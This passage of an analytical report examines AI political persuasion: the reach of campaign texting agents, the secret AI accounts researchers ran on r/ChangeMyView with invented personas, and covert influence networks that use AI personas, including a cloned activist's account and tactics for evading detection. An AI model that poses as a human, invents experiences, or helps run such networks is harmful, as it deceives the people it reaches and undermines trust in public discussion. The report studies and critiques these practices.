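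Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI but doesn't require it, although California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose it in the first message. Andrew Missey, the other co-founder, said anecdotally that some people write more and longer messages when they know they are texting with an AI. Justice, whose company sells a rival kind of texting, considers the practice unethical and thinks a disclaimer makes it much better but defeats the original purpose of texting voters.

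### How many people reply

Vector Political has given the most complete figures. Santalucia told NPR that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had "over 20,000 to 30,000 conversations". He said 5 to 10% of people respond, and 10 to 20% of those continue for ten texts or more. A few talk to the agent for hours.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If each text had gone to a different person, a response rate of 5 to 10% would mean 125,000 to 250,000 people answering, five to ten times the 25,000 conversations. One possible explanation is that campaigns text the same people repeatedly. At five texts each, 2.5 million texts would go to 500,000 people, and 5% of them is 25,000. Another is that Vector only counts long exchanges as conversations. Ten to 20% of the 125,000 to 250,000 responders would be 12,500 to 50,000 people, which also fits. One in twenty people texted talks to the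 agent under the first explanation, while under the second only about one in a hundred does so at any length and many more send a line or two, presumably including some who write "stop" or "wrong number".

aKillion's figures contain a similar puzzle. Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, relayed the results of a campaign that sent nearly 71,000 texts. The response rate was 2%, which makes about 1,420 people. Nearly 14% of those who "engaged" became donors, which would be about 200, but the campaign received only 115 contributions. Since every donor gives at least once, the engaged group can't have been much larger than 820. The other 600 or so must have responded in some way that didn't count as engaging. Many of them may have been opting out, because the stated opt-out rate of under 1% allows for up to 710 such people. If so, the share who really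 talked was closer to 1.2% than to 2%. The companies also reported a peak response rate of 4.77% and called it nearly five times the industry standard, which puts the standard at about 1%.

The response rate in Wisconsin was in the same range. Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received its texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded.

Few people answer campaign texts, probably in part because they get so many. Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts* cited an estimate from the company RoboKiller that Wisconsin residents received 46 million political texts in 30 days of an earlier campaign season, about 13 for each registered voter. Apple and other companies have since added filters that move such texts out of the main inbox. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who gets up to five a day, told NPR that even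 with a helpful AI, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that". Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate".

### From replies to votes

A simple formula connects these response rates with the persuasion experiments:

people moved = people contacted × share who converse × share moved per conversation

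For Wisconsin, the first two factors are 1.1 million and 0.9%, which gives 10,000 conversations. Nobody measured the third, but if 3 in 100 of the people who conversed switched to Taylor, the agent changed about 300 votes. The group gave only a minimum number of responses, so the total may have been higher. At 21,000 conversations, or 1.9% of the people texted, the same assumption gives about 630 votes. The table shows how the estimate changes with the two uncertain factors. Its last row uses the highest response rate Vector claims.

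| Share of 1.1 million who converse | 1 in 100 switch | 3 in 100 switch | 10 in 100 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1.9% | 210 | 630 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 3,300 | 11,000 |

The first column may be more accurate if most replies are a line or two, since the laboratory conversations lasted several exchanges. The last column is conceivable for undecided voters in a race they know little about. It would require an effect close to those researchers measured minutes after conversations that participants were paid to have, and most of that effect fades within months.

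Even the largest figure in the table is small for a statewide race. Taylor won easily. In the previous year's contest for the same court, 2.36 million people voted and the winner led by about 239,000 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Supreme Court*. To overturn that lead, an operator would have needed to switch nearly 120,000 voters. If 3 in 100 conversations switched a voter, that would have taken about 4 million conversations, more than the number of people who voted.

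Ordinary texts may have a larger effect. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reported an experiment in the 2018 midterms in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points over a control group that received none. Among 1.1 million people, that would be 2,750 extra voters. This estimate is firmer than the 3 in 100 because it compares real voters and includes those who ignored the text. Tech for Campaigns, which has an interest in the answer, found in 2018 that people who got a message were one percent more likely to vote. If that means one percentage point, the gain would be 11,000 voters.

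However, extra voters and switched voters affect the margin differently. A person who switches from one candidate to the other changes it by two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Persuading an undecided person who would otherwise have picked at random changes it by one vote on average. An extra voter adds one vote to whichever side they prefer. If the 2,750 extra voters split evenly, the margin stays the same. If they split 60 to 40, the favoured candidate gains 550 votes, about as many as from 300 people switching sides. Campaigns gain far more by sending turnout texts to supporters. If nine in ten of the extra voters back the candidate, the gain is 2,200 votes. A group that texts undecided voters, as Defend Our Courts did, has to persuade them as well as get them to the polls.

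### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described a version of this formula. He divided persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. Most laboratory studies of AI test only the second step, because the researchers pay participants to give the message their attention. Chen and colleagues tried to measure both steps.

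Their first experiment, in December 2024, included 5,198 Americans. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the cheaper college tuition that state residents pay. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from his own experience, and a control group watched something unrelated. On a five-point scale of agreement, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

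The teacher's video was longer than a normal campaign advertisement and covered only one issue. In a second experiment with 5,267 people, Chen and colleagues therefore used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer Claude model and three issues. The chatbot argued the conservative side on one of the issues. It again had no consistent advantage over the advertisements, which did slightly better on the finer of the two measures.

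Because acceptance was about equal, the comparison depended on the cost of getting a message received. Chen and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, ordinary Meta advertisements, and Meta advertisements that offered a dollar to chat. With the dollar offer, a conversation cost $2.64. They assumed that each conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, so that one person in twenty stays persuaded. That puts the cost per persuaded voter at $53, compared with $48 for Prolific and $74 for the ordinary advertisements. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75. For video advertising, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of five cents per view and a lasting effect on one viewer in 2,000, or $100 per persuaded voter.

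A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who now supports cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants. Changing which candidate that person votes for could cost much more. The chatbots' price advantage also depends on the severe discount, explained earlier, that Chen and colleagues applied only to advertisements.

They concluded that advertising is still much easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain 5,500 supporters and have no one left there to contact. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The share was the same in Wisconsin, even though the people who responded to this advertisement were paid.

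But the figures for Meta and YouTube differ less than the conclusion suggests. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, while showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000. Per million people reached, that is 500 for YouTube and about 440 for the chatbot. The case for advertising is stronger than these figures suggest. If advertisements keep 14% of their laboratory effect in real life, which was the experts' median guess, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people. The Meta response rate is also probably higher than a campaign would get, because the advertisements came from a university, which people tend to trust more. And the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific users did, so a five-point effect may be too high for them.

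### Whether reach is the limit

Simon argued in September 2026 that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future and to hinder good uses too, such as a health service trying to help people quit smoking.

In a related argument published two weeks after the midterms, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) noted that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use AI systems that out-argue experts in studies. If that skill carried over to real life, Tadepalli reasoned, we should expect to see it working, but he found no evidence that it does. His explanation, given in the subtitle, is that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen".

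The lack of visible effects after the midterms supports the view that AI texting had little influence overall, but it doesn't show whether the conversations failed to persuade people or there were just too few of them. If the estimates for Wisconsin are roughly right, an agent that persuades 3% of the people it talks to changes a few hundred votes in a race with more than two million. Nobody could distinguish that from no effect by looking at the results. The campaigns' secrecy also makes it harder to know where to look for effects.

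Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, also concludes that AI's advantage probably doesn't extend to the real world, but warns that this is surprisingly hard to know. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention, which makes reach partly a matter of skill. A system that learns to write opening lines that twice as many people answer has become more persuasive, and by the formula it has doubled its influence, just as it would by changing twice as many minds per conversation. Reach is a limit mainly because it is so low, at 1%. It could rise a lot, but campaigns have been trying for years to get voters to answer.

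One reply to the argument is that costs will fall. Cheaper models would make little difference, since running the model made up only one or two per cent of the cost of a conversation. More persuasive models can lower the cost per persuaded voter, because the campaign spreads the same recruitment costs over more converts. In the later tests by Chen and colleagues, newer models had about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement on the tuition question. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, from 5 points to 7.5, the most expensive route in the earlier study would drop from $74 to about $49 per persuaded voter, though the number of people willing to talk would stay the same.

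At current rates, AI texting could not have reversed even a statewide result as close as Wisconsin's in 2016. Donald Trump won the state by fewer than 25,000 votes, so about 12,000 of his voters would have had to switch. If 3 in 100 people switch after a conversation, that takes 400,000 conversations. At a response rate of 0.9%, a campaign would need to text some 44 million people, in a state with fewer than 4 million registered voters. With a 10% response rate and 10 in 100 switching, it would need to text 1.2 million people, about as many as Defend Our Courts texted. Both of those rates are optimistic, and the opposing campaign can buy the same software. However, today's rates could already matter in a local race decided by a few dozen votes.

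Chen and colleagues worry most that someone could gain control of an AI assistant and exploit people's growing reliance on such systems for political information to persuade them on a mass scale. Users start those conversations themselves, and six leading chatbots together had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. All of the Wisconsin agent's conversations would be negligible by comparison. Simon's and Tadepalli's argument is therefore strongest for operators who have to approach strangers.

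### Evidence from outside the laboratory

No one appears to have published a measured effect of AI texting on votes in 2026. The nearest thing to a field test is *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which an automated agent talked to people over social media about prejudice against transgender people. The agent used an older design. It detected which topic had come up and sent a matching script instead of writing its own messages. The scripts contained information and stories about other people's experiences, and were adapted from those that canvassers had used in an earlier door-to-door experiment.

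The estimated effect on attitudes was positive and statistically significant after adjustment. But people dropped out of the groups at different rates, which can mimic persuasion. If people who dislike the message leave, those who remain are more sympathetic on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible effects under different assumptions about the missing people, and that range includes zero. The problem is worse for campaign agents, because 99 in 100 people are missing from the start.

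A campaign could test more clearly whether a persuasive agent changes votes by using its own software to randomly assign each voter who replies to either that agent or one that only gives polling places and opening hours. If the persuasive agent wins over 3 in 100 of these voters, about 4,400 survey answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the effect. More than 10,000 people wrote back to Defend Our Courts, so a single state campaign could come close to running this test if most of them also answered the survey. Comparing everyone the campaign texted with a control group would be impractical for measuring vote choice, because detecting a change as small as 300 votes in 1.1 million would require surveying around 50 million people in each group.

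## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers with links to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post opinions they think may be flawed and let others argue against them. A poster whose view changes gives a "delta" to whoever changed it. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

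The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reported that the researchers launched 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 continued for four months. Together they posted perhaps 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the AI accounts on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told the forum's users. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts.

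### How the software produced a reply

The researchers described their method in a draft they shared with the moderators, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

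For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, presumably because an instant reply would have looked suspicious. The researchers said one of them had reviewed every comment for harmful content.

### What the deltas show

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
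|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that their AI had surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". They placed the personalised replies in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters and the 98th percentile of those with a long record of earning deltas.

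These figures are weak evidence. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because they dropped every post that was later deleted. Perhaps people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the rates. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, or 7.7%. That is nearly three times the human rate, but less than half the rate for generic replies. The 7.7% figure may be too low, since the total could include comments from shadow-banned accounts, which no user could have rewarded.

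The comparison with humans wasn't randomised either. The experiment randomly assigned posts to the AI conditions, but the human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post. That includes people who wrote only a line or two, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) pointed out that some of the supposedly human commenters may also have used AI.

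A delta is also a looser measure than the 100-point scales in survey experiments. A poster can award one for reconsidering a single aspect of an opinion, and nobody checked a month later whether the posters' views had stayed changed. The posters had also invited others to change their minds.

The comparison between the personalised and generic replies is sounder because the researchers randomised it. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, and chance could easily produce one several times as large. Profiling people from their posting histories was the most intrusive part of the design, and it had no detectable benefit. This fits the small gains from personalisation in controlled experiments. The community-aligned replies did clearly worse, but they all came from one model, while the other two conditions used three. The moderators objected that mixing models makes the results hard to interpret,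 which is true of this comparison.

These numbers matter little now, because the contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against debaters and canvassers is much better evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people.

### Invented lives

The AI accounts posed as people with invented identities and experiences. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators listed some of the personas: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers' planned instructions barred the models from lying about facts but let them make up a persona and past experiences.

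Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. They found that 67% of the comments referred to the other person's identity (46%), claimed one for the writer (43%), or both. The claimed identities were all false, since the writer was a language model. Some were mundane, as in a comment that mentioned a job in tech and meeting insightful construction workers while arguing that ordinary people understand politics well enough.

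Appeals to personal experience appeared in 65% of comments and claims to formal credentials in only 4%. This makes sense as a tactic, because other users can test a self-described lawyer with a legal question but can hardly test a story about somebody's childhood. The 65% figure is less certain than the figures for identity. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but for appeals to authority, which include appeals to experience, they relied on another study's validation of the same labeling scheme.

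Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the accounts with human commenters on the same forum. In earlier studies, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Nearly all the AI comments claimed some kind of authority, and they used outside sources (75%) even more often than experience. The AI comments were also more combative. Of these, 93% contained some disagreement or correction, often alongside a concession, whereas humans had agreed and disagreed about equally often.

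The human figures come from other threads and other samples, so part of the contrast may reflect the topics or the length of the comments. A typical AI comment was 226 words, easily long enough for both a citation and an anecdote. Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work. The archive also doesn't record which model or condition produced a comment, so nobody can use it to tell whether, for example, Claude invented more life stories than Llama, or whether profiling led to more of them.

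Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments and did not test whether those with invented identities earned more deltas. Passing as human may not make an AI more persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model argued with every participant, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

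An account that admitted to being an AI could not have posted on r/ChangeMyView, so the false identities let the operator reach the forum's users, whether or not they made the comments more persuasive. They also let the accounts offer personal experience as evidence. A statement such as "I was a patient there, and this is what happened" is a reason to believe something only if the speaker really was a patient, and an AI has never been one.

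For this reason the case fits some definitions of manipulation better than others. The forum requires every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so users knew the comments were meant to change their minds. The comments therefore arguably don't meet Smith and Eslami's definition, which requires a hidden aim, although the research purpose was secret. A large share of them do count as manipulation if deception is enough.

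### The dispute over consent

The researchers defended the secrecy as a way to make the experiment realistic. Participants in earlier experiments knew they were being studied and were often paid. The researchers argued that such people can't show how anyone reacts to persuasion they are unaware of, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors". They added that the forum's users ask for counter-arguments and that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach.

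The committee had, however, called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its advice isn't binding. The researchers informed nobody until the end and knowingly broke the forum's ban on AI. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

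Ethics committees sometimes allow research without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out the usual conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be unanswerable by other methods, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the research. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. In a community such as a school or a forum, researchers need permission from whoever is in charge. Hurst thought the trauma counsellor persona probably ruled out "low risk", though she admitted she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

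The moderators argued that the secrecy was unnecessary because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. This only partly supports their point, since a downloaded copy shows how posters responded to human commenters but not how they would have responded to an AI. Their better argument is that the researchers never asked the moderators for permission. The moderators would have refused, and they regard the forum as "a decidedly human space".

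Some of the harm also falls on people who never encountered the accounts. The research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked, in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), whether the forum can serve its purpose if members suspect each other of being bots. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the researchers had also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the accounts impersonated. The researchers checked comments one at a time, which would not prevent either harm.

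The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised to review future experiments more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

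The University of Zurich later distanced itself from the project. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the study when it ran. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, told a colleague they had received dozens of death threats. They eventually issued a "full and deeply felt apology".

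The Atlantic regretted that nobody will be able to assess the persuasion result properly without a published paper. The moderators feared that publication would encourage other researchers to run similar undisclosed experiments. Because the study's comparison with humans was so weak, the lack of a paper probably did little harm to science.

### What survey experiments could not have found

According to the researchers, no user suggested that an AI had written the accounts' comments, but Reddit's own systems had hidden most of the accounts within two weeks. A survey experiment is a poor test of whether people would suspect an AI, because its participants expect the researchers to have a hidden purpose.

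Unlike the campaigns that text voters, the accounts could also easily find people to talk to, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView invites others to challenge their view. Other members read the public replies as well, and the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. But an operator can't increase the number of these invitations, which depends on how many people post.

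The Reddit accounts never had to wait for their subject to come up, which matters a great deal if *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is right. Kalla randomly assigned some of his 3,160 participants to a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Unlike the Reddit users, they knew they were using an AI, but not what it was trying to do. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

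The AI accounts' 1,532 archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so hardly any poster encountered two of the accounts in the same discussion. The experiment therefore couldn't show how people respond to synthetic consensus.

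## Covert political networks run with AI personas

Political operators use AI accounts in groups, and some sell the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a business that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients with different political aims in several countries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called this "influence-as-a-service". It thought the messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns but could not confirm that any government was involved.

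The operator used Claude to direct the personas as well as to write for them. When a real user posted something, Claude decided, based on the client's aims, whether a persona should comment on the post, like it, share it or ignore it. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, kept each persona consistent across platforms and wrote prompts for image generators.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or hundreds per persona. That figure is closer to a count of people contacted than a measure of the operator's reach, because a persona can comment on a post and never get a reply. None of the content went viral. According to Anthropic, the operator promoted moderate political views through long-term contact rather than trying to go viral.

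### Two Chinese networks and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators used ChatGPT more as an office assistant. In the group OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", they posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices at a power grid operator's auction, based on a genuine report in a regional newspaper. Fake accounts on X then posted such material next to links to real news stories.

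The "Tech and Tariffs" group produced comments and cartoons that attacked American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology. Its operators wanted President Trump in the cartoons and China's leader, Xi Jinping, left out. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

The staff behind the data-centre posts probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and to extract usernames, format worksheets and polish their work reports. One report contained a plan for Facebook. Staff would build believable personas around daily life and have them interact with each other so that the engagement looked natural. They would also test different topics and formats, and keep backup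 accounts in case Facebook deleted the originals.

Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale. OpenAI isn't neutral. It depends on data centres, and X accounts connected to the tariff group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. But the rating is probably honest, because a company that wanted to discredit opponents of data centres would have had little reason to rate the foreign campaign so low.

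Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts influence operations by how far their content spreads, because outsiders seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations, devised the scale in 2020. Most of the examples below come from two later publications. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) covers two that OpenAI exposed in October.

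| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets, many of them praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | About 300 fake accounts in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, which Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
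| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | Fake journalists, run from Iran, who placed almost 100 articles |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | A Russian-run "think tank" in Latin America |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these cases |

The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and it suits posts better than conversations. An operator who won over 10,000 people through private messages on one platform might still be rated Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar objection and proposes a framework that considers individual conversations with AI and how far personas become part of a community.

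### What the GoLaxy documents show

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large and competitive industry of private companies that manipulate opinion for Chinese provincial governments. In 2016 the central government made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents". Even courts and hospitals now buy software that tracks online criticism. Many vendors also sell tools for steering the discussion that let a manager assign tasks to human commenters, send them talking points and time their posts.

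GoLaxy, a Beijing company, became known abroad when 399 pages of its internal documents leaked. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Benson and Goldstein, who had found the documents a year earlier, report in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) that GoLaxy builds profiles of people from social media data and then engages them through adaptable AI personas. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that the company had apparently run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

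GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the reporting misinformation. According to the New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, it also began removing references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked the documents. Most are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used that model for its personas.

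The documents are therefore better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it has done. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts researchers traced through the files were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing, and people ran most of the industry's products with help from software. Ohlberg expects language models to matter most abroad, because these firms have few staff who write foreign languages well.

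### An operation that held conversations

All of these operators mainly published posts or articles. Anthropic's 2026 report also describes an operation that used live conversation. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. They cloned his account, told Claude in Persian that it was now this person, and used it to talk politics with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was involved.

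The operators also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people. The cloned accounts once sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

People answer someone they know, so cloning an activist's account avoids the trouble campaign texters have getting strangers to reply. It also limits the size of the operation, because an activist has only so many contacts. Those contacts may face a greater danger than having their opinions changed. They told their political views to people who were compiling files on Iranians, and a file could endanger them if the authorities obtained it. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two based on the movement's own media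 channels and amplifier accounts, so the rating doesn't reflect the conversations.

### How AI personas differ from older bots

Schroeder and colleagues argue in a January 2026 *Science* paper that such personas could become far more powerful than earlier bot networks. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared the old networks to megaphones that repeat one script, while AI personas can hold a conversation and learn from it. They attribute the difference to five capabilities, some of which are clearer than others in the known cases.

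Schroeder and colleagues list coordination first. In an old network, a person schedules the posts and the accounts repeat them. The researchers expect thousands of personas to adapt to local conditions by themselves and synchronise periodically with a central program. The Iranian exiles had a simple version of this, a shared AI agent with memory files that listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. The files let the agent keep producing content without someone directing each session, but a human committee still had to approve the content.

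AI agents could also map who talks to whom, find receptive communities and tailor their appeals to them. According to Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company tried something like this in Malaysia, loading census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies into its software to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. Tailoring the arguments added little in the persuasion experiments, but they didn't test choosing whom to approach, which could matter more.

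Human-like behaviour should help personas evade detectors, but the evidence that covert networks achieve it is mixed. The Malaysian platform "warmed up" about a thousand fake accounts with ordinary activity before using them. But the French agency's supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Self-optimisation, in which a network tests many messages and spreads the most successful ones, requires measurable feedback, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version. An operator whose posts get no response has little to learn from. Likes and views are also poor substitutes for changes of opinion, especially if the operator produces them. The Malaysian dashboards tracked likes and views that the platform's own fake accounts generated, so an operator who used software to optimise for those numbers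 would learn nothing about voters.

The last capability is persistence. AI personas can stay in a community around the clock for years, and Schroeder and colleagues think this could gradually change the community's language and norms. The influence-as-a-service business pursued long-term contact, though nobody has shown that it worked. Personas can persist only if their accounts survive, and Reddit quickly hid most of the Zurich researchers' accounts. Kalla's eight-week experiment found little effect from a hidden agenda, but it used a single chatbot rather than a crowd.

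### Why false agreement can persuade

Schroeder and colleagues worry most that many personas can together create synthetic consensus. People have good reason to treat agreement as evidence. If five strangers separately report that a clinic turns patients away, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. The "wisdom of crowds", in which the combined judgement of many people can beat an expert's, also depends on people judging independently.

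Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each person who comments on it is right 60% of the time. One comment in favour multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five independent comments raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If the five commenters all repeat one honest source who is right 60% of the time, the probability is only 60%. If one operator controls all five accounts and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the comments provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

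A reader who mistakes the operator's accounts for independent people will therefore be 38 percentage points too confident. None of the comments needs a good argument to add to this effect, as long as readers believe each persona is a separate person.

Suspicion protects readers, but it also makes real agreement less useful. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one operator controls all five accounts. Five independent people will all support a true claim only about 8% of the time (0.6 multiplied by itself five times), and a false one about 1% of the time. An operator's accounts always agree, so once the reader allows for that chance, five comments in favour raise the probability that the claim is true to only 61%, even if the commenters are real. Schroeder and colleagues similarly warn that trust may fall as people realise how much online speech could come from AI, and that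 some real users will be mistaken for bots.

Operators understand the value of seeming independent. According to Anthropic, an internal report from the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". Staff who wrote for Russian state media with Claude's help passed claims through a series of outlets so that the claims would look independently confirmed. This technique is older than AI and doesn't require any conversation, but language models make it easier to produce many versions of a claim.

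It is less clear how much synthetic consensus changes opinions in practice. Schroeder and colleagues assert that people follow their peers more than the evidence, but they describe the harms to democracy as conditional and don't estimate how large they would be. Each participant in the persuasion experiments argued with only one speaker, so the experiments can't show what a crowd of personas would add.

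### Weak operations or weak detection

There is little evidence so far that these networks sway the public. Most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases attracted little or no genuine engagement. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified had almost no visible audience. The content that reached the most real people ran on state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that already had listeners.

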